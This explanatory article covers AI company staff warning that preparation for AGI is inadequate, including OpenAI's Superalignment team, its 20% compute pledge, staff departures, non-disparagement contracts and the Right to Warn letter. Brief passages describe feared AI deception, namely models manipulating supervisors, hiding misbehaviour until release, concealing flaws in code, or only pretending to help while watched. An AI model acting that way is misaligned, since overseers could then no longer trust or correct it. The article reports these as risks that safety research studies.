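# Warnings by AI company staff that preparation for AGI is inadequate

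## What the warnings claim and who has made them

Since 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly warned that their companies are not prepared for the AI systems they are trying to build. Some resigned and explained why. Others signed open letters, a few of them anonymously. Several still hold senior research posts at the companies they criticise. Some complain that nobody knows how to control the coming systems, while others complain that managers gave the safety team too little computing power.

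### The systems and the vocabulary

A frontier company, or lab, is one that trains the most capable AI models of its day. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what the systems can do and sets no threshold of size or training compute, so what counts as frontier changes as the technology does. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, named seven companies that openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI): OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI.

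OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". William Saunders (2024), who spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, described it to the US Senate in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* as systems that could act on their own for long periods and do most of the jobs people do. Toner instead described it as AI "roughly as smart as a human", and warned senators that experts disagree widely about what would count. Two people who both expect AGI in three years may therefore be expecting different systems. OpenAI now relies on the term less, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a newer set of principles from its chief executive, Sam Altman, that focuses more on the present.

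Superintelligence is a more advanced stage than AGI. Toner loosely defines it as an AI system far smarter or more capable than any human. Most of those who spoke out in 2024 warned about AGI, but by September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, was warning about "self-improving superintelligence".

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and to hold to acceptable values, including in situations its training did not cover. Training makes this difficult because, as Saunders described it, human supervisors reward a system when it appears to be doing the right thing. As long as supervisors can tell good work from bad, a system that appears to be doing the right thing usually is. Saunders worried about systems capable enough to find new ways of manipulating their supervisors, or to hide misbehaviour until after release. Toner called the existing safety methods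 "bandaids" that were unlikely to keep working as systems got smarter. Two years later, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave a similar assessment, saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their more capable successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Fortune (2026) attributes to Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses the term only for the point at which a system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic had not reached that point in June 2026, but it had made progress towards it. Its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May. On a recurring test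 of making a small training program run faster, Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and the company also reports that people were still better at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust.

If each generation of models shortens the work of building the next, the people who test and oversee them have less time per generation, but the same models can also do safety research. OpenAI expects AI doing AI research to set the pace of progress within a few years, and argues that its alignment researchers will need such systems to make fast progress. The plan to have AI do much of the work of aligning later AI is called automated alignment research. In an early trial, Anthropic gave Claude-powered agents the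 open problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored them on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

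A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do when it finds them. Toner classed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as voluntary "if-then commitments". For example, a company might promise that if a model proves able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company will add specified protections before release. The number of companies with such a policy more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Implementation can be mixed, according to the *Second key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

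### What it would mean to be ready

The most careful definition of readiness comes from Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's executives and board on AGI readiness until October 2024. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he defined "ready for AGI" as "readiness to safely, securely, and beneficially develop, deploy, and govern increasingly capable AI systems". The definition leaves out the term AGI, which Brundage thought was overloaded and too binary, as if AGI would arrive on a single day. His wording allows a company to be more or less ready for each new system. It also covers much more than alignment, since a company with a perfectly aligned model would still not be ready if a foreign government could steal it.

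Brundage then distinguished a company's readiness to steward increasingly powerful capabilities from the world's readiness to manage them, which includes regulating the companies. Either could exist without the other. For example, a lab might do everything right and still release systems into a society with no plan for the people whose work they replace. Brundage thought politics and culture were unprepared for a world in which people need not work.

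He also distinguished between being ready now and being on track to be ready in time. In 2024 he said that no frontier lab was ready, and neither was the world. He gave no verdict on whether they were on track, which he said depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard the technical problem turned out to be. In much of their argument, companies and their critics blur this distinction. For example, a company told that it is not ready may respond by describing its progress, which only addresses whether it is on track.

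### Four charges

The warnings contain at least four separate claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

One claim is that the technical problem of making AGI safe is unsolved. "No one knows how to ensure that AGI systems will be safe and controlled," Saunders told the senators. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. The companies barely dispute the claim, and OpenAI itself calls alignment "a hard research problem". If the claim is true, it applies to every lab. It does not accuse anyone of misconduct, unless one also holds that nobody should build a system that no one can make safe.

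Some warnings criticize the priorities of particular managers. When Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Saunders said that the leaders of Leike's team left after struggling to get the resources they needed. The complaint that a company gives safety too little attention or computing power can be true of some labs and not others. A company can respond by changing how it allocates resources, and outsiders could check whether it had done so if it published the figures.

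*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024, argues that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves because they have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. Toner, who had sat on one such structure, the nonprofit board that governs OpenAI, told senators that it taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". On this view, a generous safety budget does little to solve the problem, because the management that granted it can withdraw it. Oversight has to come from outside the company, for instance through independent audits and legal protection for whistleblowers.

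The remaining charge is that competition prevents any company from preparing properly, however good its intentions. Steven Adler, another researcher who left OpenAI, called the situation a "really bad equilibrium" in a post quoted by Fortune (2025). He argued that even if one lab wants to be responsible, rivals can cut corners to catch up, so everyone speeds up. OpenAI had already warned in its charter of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. In July 2026, staff at frontier AI companies made the same diagnosis in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Anthropic's chief executive,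 Dario Amodei, signed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Executives can endorse this charge more comfortably than the others because it blames the situation rather than their companies. It can even give them a reason to keep building, if stopping would leave the field to someone worse.

A speaker may hold one of these views and reject another. Saunders made all four charges in a single short statement. Brundage thought that no lab was ready and that labs cut corners partly because they expect others to, but he said he was not singling out OpenAI and encouraged people to work there. Coxon condemned both OpenAI and Anthropic, but on different grounds. He said that OpenAI's staff had not deeply taken in what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks well and were racing anyway because they believed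 no rival would be as responsible. His complaint about the safety work at both companies, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, was that it is inadequate to the pressure around it, not that it is fake. Whether someone left a company is also a poor guide to what they believe. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's alignment effort with Leike and left the same week, said he was confident that the company would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Hubinger was still at Anthropic when he said that there was no plan for superintelligence in sight.

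### The main episodes

- May 2024: Sutskever and Leike leave OpenAI, which dissolves the Superalignment team they led.
- 4 June 2024: Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the Right to Warn letter.
- 17 September 2024: Toner and Saunders testify at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) hearing.
- 23 October 2024: Brundage announces that he is leaving OpenAI.
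- January 2025: Adler announces his exit from OpenAI.
- February 2026: One researcher leaves Anthropic and another leaves OpenAI in the same week.
- 28 July 2026: Staff of several frontier companies publish "Pacing the Frontier".
- 8 September 2026: Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic.

The number of people behind these episodes varies widely. The Right to Warn letter had 13 signatories, six of them anonymous. "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 on the day it appeared and more than 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. But it asked for less, only that the US government help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. That is a claim about the world's readiness, and people could sign it without thinking poorly of their employer. Staff who go further may well be a minority.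 During the departures of February 2026, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* reported that most staff at these companies remained optimistic that they could steer the technology without great damage to society or jobs.

Staff have also protested about matters other than preparation for AGI. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging limits on military AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). In the week that Brundage left, Fortune (2024) reported a complaint by another former OpenAI researcher, Suchir Balaji, that the company had broken copyright law in training its models. Advertising was a central concern of the researcher who left OpenAI in February 2026, so that departure was only partly a warning about AGI. These disputes concern how a company gets its data, makes its money or chooses its customers, and they would remain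 if AI never improved again, whereas the warnings about AGI depend on the expectation that AI will improve.

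## The charge that OpenAI put products before safety

The best-documented case behind the complaint that managers neglected safety is OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, said how much it would commit to the problem, and closed the team a little over ten months later. Outsiders can check some of what the departing researchers said about those months, such as whether the team got the computing power it was promised and how many people left. Whether OpenAI had a bad safety culture and whether its leaders deserved trust are matters of judgement, and the people who judged them had seen different parts of the company.

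### The team and its plan

In its announcement *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023), OpenAI admitted that it had no way to steer or control a superintelligent AI, or to prevent one from going rogue. It thought such a system might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual training method of the time, people pick the better of a model's answers. This method has the weakness that Saunders described, because people can only reward what looks right to them. Two weeks later, Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, told Rob Wiblin of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that GPT-4 could not write code complicated enough to hide a deliberate flaw from a reviewer, but that a later model might. Leike described the team's job as distinguishing a system that really wants to help from one that only pretends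 to while people are watching, when the two look identical to those people.

OpenAI's answer was to automate alignment research by building an AI researcher about as capable as a human one and running it at very large scale. It would first have to align that researcher. The team planned to use AI systems to help people evaluate work too hard to judge unaided, an approach called scalable oversight, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside a model. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests could detect them. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview by Daniel Filan, Leike said he wanted to hand over 99% or more of the tasks in alignment research to AI, and gave mid-2027 as the target for solving the whole problem.

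Computing power mattered more to this plan than to most safety research, because the number of copies OpenAI could run would limit how much work the automated researcher did. But Leike also told Wiblin that nothing the field had in 2023 was really ready "to just be run at scale", so by his account the largest computing costs would come later.

### What the 20% promise covered

OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. The promise covered only compute OpenAI had already secured, and committed it to the problem rather than specifically to Leike's team. It is easy to misremember as a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power for that team.

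The pledge covered a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so later purchases did not count. Leike told Wiblin that the total included everything OpenAI could use at that moment and everything it had already ordered. As an illustration, if OpenAI's capacity then doubled every year, the pledged amount would be 2.5% of the total three years later. Leike did not think the share of the total was the right measure. He compared the pledge with OpenAI's earlier spending on alignment, and said the increase was a lot more than threefold.

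OpenAI set no schedule for providing the computing power over the four years. A person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody ever explained how to calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each year, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have provided almost nothing by May 2024 and still kept its promise, which runs until July 2027.

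OpenAI also did not promise the computing power to the Superalignment team alone. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. Leike told Wiblin at the time that the computing power was for the problem, and that another team that was good at scaling up methods might end up using a lot of it. Still, readers had some reason to take the pledge as the team's budget, since a single sentence in the opening lines of the announcement introduced both the new team and the 20%.

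OpenAI described the pledge more loosely a year later. In July 2024, five U.S. senators asked whether the company would honour the commitment, and Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, replied that it would. NDTV summarised the promise in Kwon's letter as one about "safety-related research". The next day Sam Altman wrote on X, in a post that appears in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, that "as we said last july", OpenAI had committed the 20% "to safety efforts across the entire company". But the 2023 pledge was narrower, because OpenAI had described the superintelligence work as additional to its efforts to make ChatGPT safe and to prevent misuse. Counting those efforts towards the 20% would make the promise much easier to keep.

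Read literally, the 2023 pledge committed OpenAI to using a fixed amount of computing power for superintelligence alignment by July 2027. The company published neither the amount nor a way to measure it, so outsiders could not have checked whether it kept the pledge.

### What the team got

Leike resigned on 14 May 2024 and explained why three days later in a thread on X. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the previous few months, that it was sometimes "struggling for compute", and that its research was getting harder and harder to do. He had joined OpenAI in early 2021 and headed its alignment work for about three years, so he would have seen the team's requests for compute and the answers to them. He may have seen less of how the rest of the company used its chips.

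On 21 May, Kahn published the fullest account of how much computing power the team received, based on interviews with half a dozen people familiar with it. They said the team relied on OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which managers reset each quarter, and never got close to 20% of the July 2023 total. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

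Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five said the team's access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had voted for the firing, and without him the team had nobody with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short from the start. If the five are right, the team lost access partly because of an unrelated dispute. The other account is arguably worse for OpenAI, because it implies that the company never budgeted for its public pledge.

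All of these people spoke anonymously, some because OpenAI's exit contracts put their equity at risk, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Still, their accounts make Leike's complaint about computing power credible, because they described the same procedure and shortfall and named the executive who said no. They do not establish that OpenAI broke its promise, since less than one of the four years had passed.

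The researchers' case does not depend on OpenAI having broken a promise, though. OpenAI had told the public that an unsolved problem might end in human extinction, yet within months it was routinely refusing chips to the team it had set up to solve that problem. In July 2023 Leike had told Wiblin he was "pretty confident" of getting more than the 20% if the team had a good plan for using it, and that "we've mostly won" if all that remained was to ask for more chips.

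### Who left, and how many

Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, announced his exit after almost a decade at the company, and that Leike immediately followed with a post saying only "I resigned". After Leike's thread appeared, OpenAI told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike publicly and said that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes.

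The team's closure is undisputed, but it is less clear how much of its work stopped, because some of its researchers took their projects to other groups. The closure did remove the only unit whose spending could have served as a rough test of the pledge. That October, when Miles Brundage left, OpenAI also disbanded a second group with a long-range remit, the AGI readiness team, and other departments absorbed it, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

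The best-known figure for the wider losses comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), he said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained by August. He had left the company by then but still had friends doing safety work there.

The published names fit Kokotajlo's count fairly well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* listed seven people who had left by May, including Sutskever, Leike and Kokotajlo. Goldman named eight more in August, including John Schulman, another cofounder. That makes fifteen, while Kokotajlo's figures imply about fourteen. His starting number of 30 is harder to confirm because it depends on who counts as working on AGI safety. The count also leaves out anyone OpenAI hired in the meantime.

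OpenAI's reply did not address the arithmetic or offer a different figure. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The company had strong reason to correct a badly wrong figure, so its failure to do so is weak evidence that the figure was roughly right.

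The count is much weaker evidence about why people left, and it does not show that all fifteen left in protest. Kokotajlo thought they were "sort of individually giving up", but admitted that he could not speak for all of them. OpenAI reportedly fired at least one of the fifteen, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for leaking information. Schulman, who went to Anthropic, wrote on X that he was not leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI, and that its leaders had been committed to investing in it.

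How much the loss matters also depends on how near AGI was, since a company with decades to spare can rebuild a team of 30. Kokotajlo believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI and unready for what would follow. Goldman contrasted this with the view of three prominent AI researchers, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, that AGI was decades away and the talk of a threat to humanity was overhyped.

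### Priorities, culture and trust

The rest of Leike's thread is harder to test. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for quite some time, until they "reached a breaking point", as Goldman and Kahn reported. The refusals of computing power are some evidence for this, because a company that rations chips has to decide whose work matters most, but they concern only one team. OpenAI was also moving towards products in 2024, when it hired a chief financial officer and a chief product officer. It could have done so while spending more on safety in absolute terms, and Leike's complaint that safety had taken "a backseat" could still be true if products grew faster.

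Leike said that OpenAI's culture had been declining for years and that the company was "long overdue in getting incredibly serious about the implications of AGI". The shortage of computing power was the only specific example he gave. He ended by urging OpenAI's employees to act with appropriate gravity, and told them he believed they could make the cultural change the company needed.

Two years later, in May 2026, the former safety researcher Rosie Campbell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said that staff commonly talked about AGI and safety when she joined in 2021, and that OpenAI "became more like a product-focused organization". According to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*, Campbell cited a case in which Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. Records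 could settle whether this happened, and it bears directly on Leike's remark about safety "processes". But it is one lapse, and OpenAI's partner released the model.

In a short online biography, Kokotajlo writes that he left OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". This is a prediction about a situation that has not yet occurred, so no budget or headcount could confirm it. He gave Goldman several reasons for his loss of confidence. He described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that the communications and lobbying departments had a growing say in what was fit to publish. As a governance researcher, he would have been well placed to notice both. He also said that Altman and Brockman seemed to have been "consolidating power" since the board crisis, but conceded that he had no access to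 what went on behind the scenes.

The board had itself complained of a lack of candour when it fired Altman. Lawfare argued in 2024 that one could at first have attributed that dispute to ordinary corporate politics. The departures made this explanation less convincing, because researchers who had never sat on the board were now voicing a similar distrust. However, the board and the departing researchers were not fully independent groups, since Sutskever belonged to both.

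Sutskever's position is the hardest to determine. He expressed confidence in OpenAI when he left, and Nolan (2025), in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, noted that he had not publicly criticised its approach to safety. As a cofounder, chief scientist and board member, he had seen more of its leadership than any of the others, but he saw little of the team's worst months. Kahn's sources said that he never returned to work or helped run the team after Altman's reinstatement.

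Sutskever was much more critical when he testified in the Musk case. RTÉ reported that he said he had spent about a year gathering evidence for OpenAI's directors of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* gives a slightly milder account, in which Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the board acted. Murati testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. The jury nonetheless sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk had sought damages and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

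The testimony makes Kokotajlo's distrust look better founded than it did in 2024. It also means that Sutskever had already built a case against Altman when he expressed confidence in the company, so his parting words are poor evidence that he was content with its leadership. He may still have meant them, since one can distrust a chief executive and expect the organisation to succeed. He told the court that OpenAI's mission is "larger than the structure", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He also put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, which gives him a reason to speak well of it. His reported complaint was about Altman's honesty, so it gives little direct support to the charge that products came before safety.

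### Different conclusions from the same company

*The Breaking Point* (digidai, 2025) records that Leike joined Anthropic on 28 May 2024, eleven days after his thread. He continued to work on scalable oversight there and was fairly hopeful. "I'm optimistic we can figure this problem out," he told TIME that year, in a profile preserved by the Longterm Wiki. Someone who thought it indefensible to build AGI at all would hardly have joined another company that was trying to build it. Leike objected to how OpenAI went about the work, and he acted as though a competitor could do better. The move also gave him a stake in one of OpenAI's rivals, although he had made his complaints before he took the job.

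Kokotajlo left the industry and now runs the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. His criticism had broadened by the time he spoke to TIME for *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He said a "sane civilization" would not be going ahead with this technology yet. He also worried that AGI would concentrate power in the hands of whoever controlled it, a danger that a larger alignment budget would not address.

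Steven Adler's statement of 27 January 2025 was broader still. Adler had left OpenAI late in 2024 after four years there, leading safety research and programmes for product launches and speculative long-term systems. He probably saw how launch dates affected safety work more closely than most of Leike's team did. Yet his post, as Nolan reported it, made no specific accusation against OpenAI. "An AGI race is a very risky gamble, with huge downside," he wrote, and he called himself "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. When he thought about where to raise a family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would make it that far.

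Adler also wrote that no lab has a solution to alignment, which the companies barely dispute. He called the race a very risky gamble but did not say what he thought the odds were. He argued that the faster the labs race, the less likely anyone is to find a solution in time. On the day Adler posted, Altman responded to a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek by saying that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases.

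Leike's 2023 plan depended on a more hopeful view of faster AI progress. He had argued to Filan that if AI automated research in general, alignment research would gain more than capabilities research, because far fewer people worked on alignment to begin with. If he was right, alignment could keep up with faster progress. But the argument assumes that automation helps both kinds of research equally, and automated researchers run on the same chips that Leike's team had struggled to get.

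## The charge that staff could not speak freely

Some of the people who described the Superalignment team's computing budget to Kahn withheld their names because they feared losing their OpenAI shares. Departing staff could keep their shares only if they promised never to criticise the company. They also had to keep the promise secret, so until May 2024 hardly anyone outside the company could have known that former staff had a financial reason to stay quiet.

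### How the exit contracts worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes the employee's own, over time. For many people, this equity was worth millions of dollars. According to Hasnain, who quotes a separation letter from a report by the news site Vox, leavers with vested equity had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep it. A leaver who signs a release of claims usually gives up the right to sue, but OpenAI's version went much further than that.

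*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post that appeared soon after Vox's first report, reproduces the contract's main clauses. The signer promised not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to anyone in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", and to keep the terms secret "now and forever". Anyone who broke either promise became liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer, with no upper limit, so a critical blog post could in principle have cost someone more than their equity.

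Beth Barnes, who signed the agreement when she left OpenAI and later led research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, learned from legal advice after signing that it was unlikely to be enforceable. Most departing staff had little chance to find that out. In two cases OpenAI gave people seven days to sign, and it also threatened to block equity sales, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, which quotes Vox's reporting. The threat mattered because OpenAI was a private company, and staff could sell their shares only when it arranged a sale.

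The post on non-disparagement agreements estimates that over 500 people may have signed one. This figure counts known former staff rather than signatures, so it is closer to an upper limit on how many of them signed. Some who left in OpenAI's early years had no equity to lose. A few others never signed, including Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, though the post does not say whether he refused or OpenAI never asked him.

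Daniel Kokotajlo did refuse when he left in April 2024, having lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave. A forum user, simeon_c, proposed raising money to compensate him, and Kokotajlo replied that the equity he had given up was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. When asked to clarify, he said the family had $15 left for every $85 he had given up. He was not yet sure what he wanted to say about OpenAI, and mainly wanted to remain able to criticise it.

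Even so, Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. Confidentiality agreements cover facts that people learn at work, whereas non-disparagement agreements also cover opinions about things that are already public. Barnes thought the confidentiality agreements restrained critics more. She had never worried about financial penalties for disparagement, but she and many other researchers had felt unable to share their criticisms beyond a small circle. She blamed this on confidentiality, the informal ways a lab can make life harder for critics or their colleagues, and researchers' own wish to be neutral experts.

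### What OpenAI took back

Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the contracts in the week that Leike and Sutskever left. Altman responded on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any document and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

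Vox then obtained documents that both men had signed, which Gizmodo took to suggest that Altman had known. His signature is weaker evidence than Gizmodo implied, since chief executives sign papers they have not read closely. Kwon is harder to excuse, because he had signed the separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. The dispute continued after the policy ended. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, and one of them declared that Altman had lied about the practice (Fortune, 2025).

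On 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. This included Kokotajlo, so he seems to have risked his equity without losing it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and released former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Kwon apologised for the distress.

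The wording of the release left some doubt. OpenAI told some people by email that it was releasing them from the agreement, and told others that it "does not intend to enforce" it, which described only its present intentions. One former employee noticed that the email lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the ban secret, and had to ask permission before telling anyone about the release. By the end of July, however, OpenAI had told a group of senators that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024).

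### The argument for a right to warn

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published on 4 June 2024, dealt with a wider problem than one company's exit paperwork. Its signatories believed, as AI companies themselves had said, that the technology carries serious risks, including human extinction. They argued that the companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how well the protective measures work, and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments and none to share it with the public, and the signatories did not trust all of them to volunteer it.

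According to this argument, if governments cannot oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements allowed those employees to raise their concerns only with the company, which might be the source of the problem.

Ordinary whistleblower protection covers people who report illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. An engineer might, for example, have discovered that managers had cut short the safety tests they publicly promised to run before a release. Such promises were mostly voluntary in 2024, so the managers might have broken no law, and an engineer who told a journalist could have had little protection.

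The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with pay that people have already earned.
2. It will give current and former staff a way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent expert body, and staff will be able to verify that the process is anonymous.
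3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other routes have failed.

The fourth principle included the concession that staff should try a company's anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists, and should never release more confidential information than they need to. Until such a process exists, they should remain free to go to the public.

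The case for publishing confidential information depends largely on there being no effective regulator. It would be weaker if an agency could demand test results and had the expertise to interpret them, though the agency would still need employees to tell it where to look.

### Who signed

Thirteen people signed, seven of them by name: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar, Neel Nanda, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Kumar and Nanda had ties to Google DeepMind, and the other eleven signers had ties to OpenAI. Five signers were current employees. Nanda, at Google DeepMind, was the only one of the five to sign by name. The other four worked at OpenAI and stayed anonymous, as did two former OpenAI employees.

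That pattern fits the signatories' statement that some of them feared retaliation, and it shows that the complaint had support among both current and former OpenAI staff. It doesn't show how widespread that support was, because the signatories selected themselves and the seven who had left OpenAI were a tiny share of its more than 500 known former staff. The low number doesn't show that most people disagreed either, because anyone who feared retaliation had a reason not to sign.

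The letter is much weaker evidence about other companies. Nobody working at Anthropic at the time signed it. Nanda, who had worked there earlier, wrote that he had nothing in particular to warn about at his current or former employer. He signed partly to make clear that the demand applied to every lab.

### Objections

*What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024), published in the technology newsletter *Platformer*, complained of a lack of detail. It found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the New York Times article that accompanied the letter, about the early release of GPT-4 in Bing that Rosie Campbell later described in court. Microsoft denied that this had happened. *Platformer* acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges felt so thin. Microsoft later reversed its denial, as the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren noted that August,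 so the complaint had substance, though readers in June could not have known that.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protection in some form but thought the fourth principle "obviously crazy". He argued that disclosing a lab's confidential information could itself be dangerous, and that the letter would let safety staff do it on their own judgement. He also thought it would backfire. By his account, lab leaders had long tolerated staff talking publicly about catastrophe as long as nobody leaked, and product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if they expected leaks. Amanda Askell of Anthropic answered that colleagues had sought her views on launches knowing that she might delay them. But her example involved objections raised inside the company, so it did not address Achiam's worry about staff taking them outside.

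The signatories' concession partly answers Achiam's objection, since it would make disclosure a last resort. It leaves open who decides that the other routes have failed. A court can eventually determine whether reported fraud occurred, but "risk-related" is a much lower and vaguer standard, and competent researchers disagree about which AI risks are real. Describing a dangerous capability may also help a competitor reproduce it, so a company could have the best reason to protect the information most worth warning about.

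OpenAI's reply did not address any of this. On the day of the letter, a spokesperson gave much the same statement that Goldman would receive in August, and pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline, which predated the letter by a couple of months, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the company, but the signatories had also asked for ways to raise them with regulators and an independent body.

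### What became of the four principles

OpenAI has largely conceded the first principle, although its promise never to cancel vested equity does not by itself guarantee that critics can sell it. In June 2024, after the May apology, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, whose rules forbid agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. They alleged that the contracts themselves were illegal, so their complaint did not rely on the letter's broader idea of a right to warn about lawful risks.

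Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' lawyers, lists four alleged violations. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and they had to keep the agreements secret. They also had to waive the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every such contract and fine OpenAI for each improper one.

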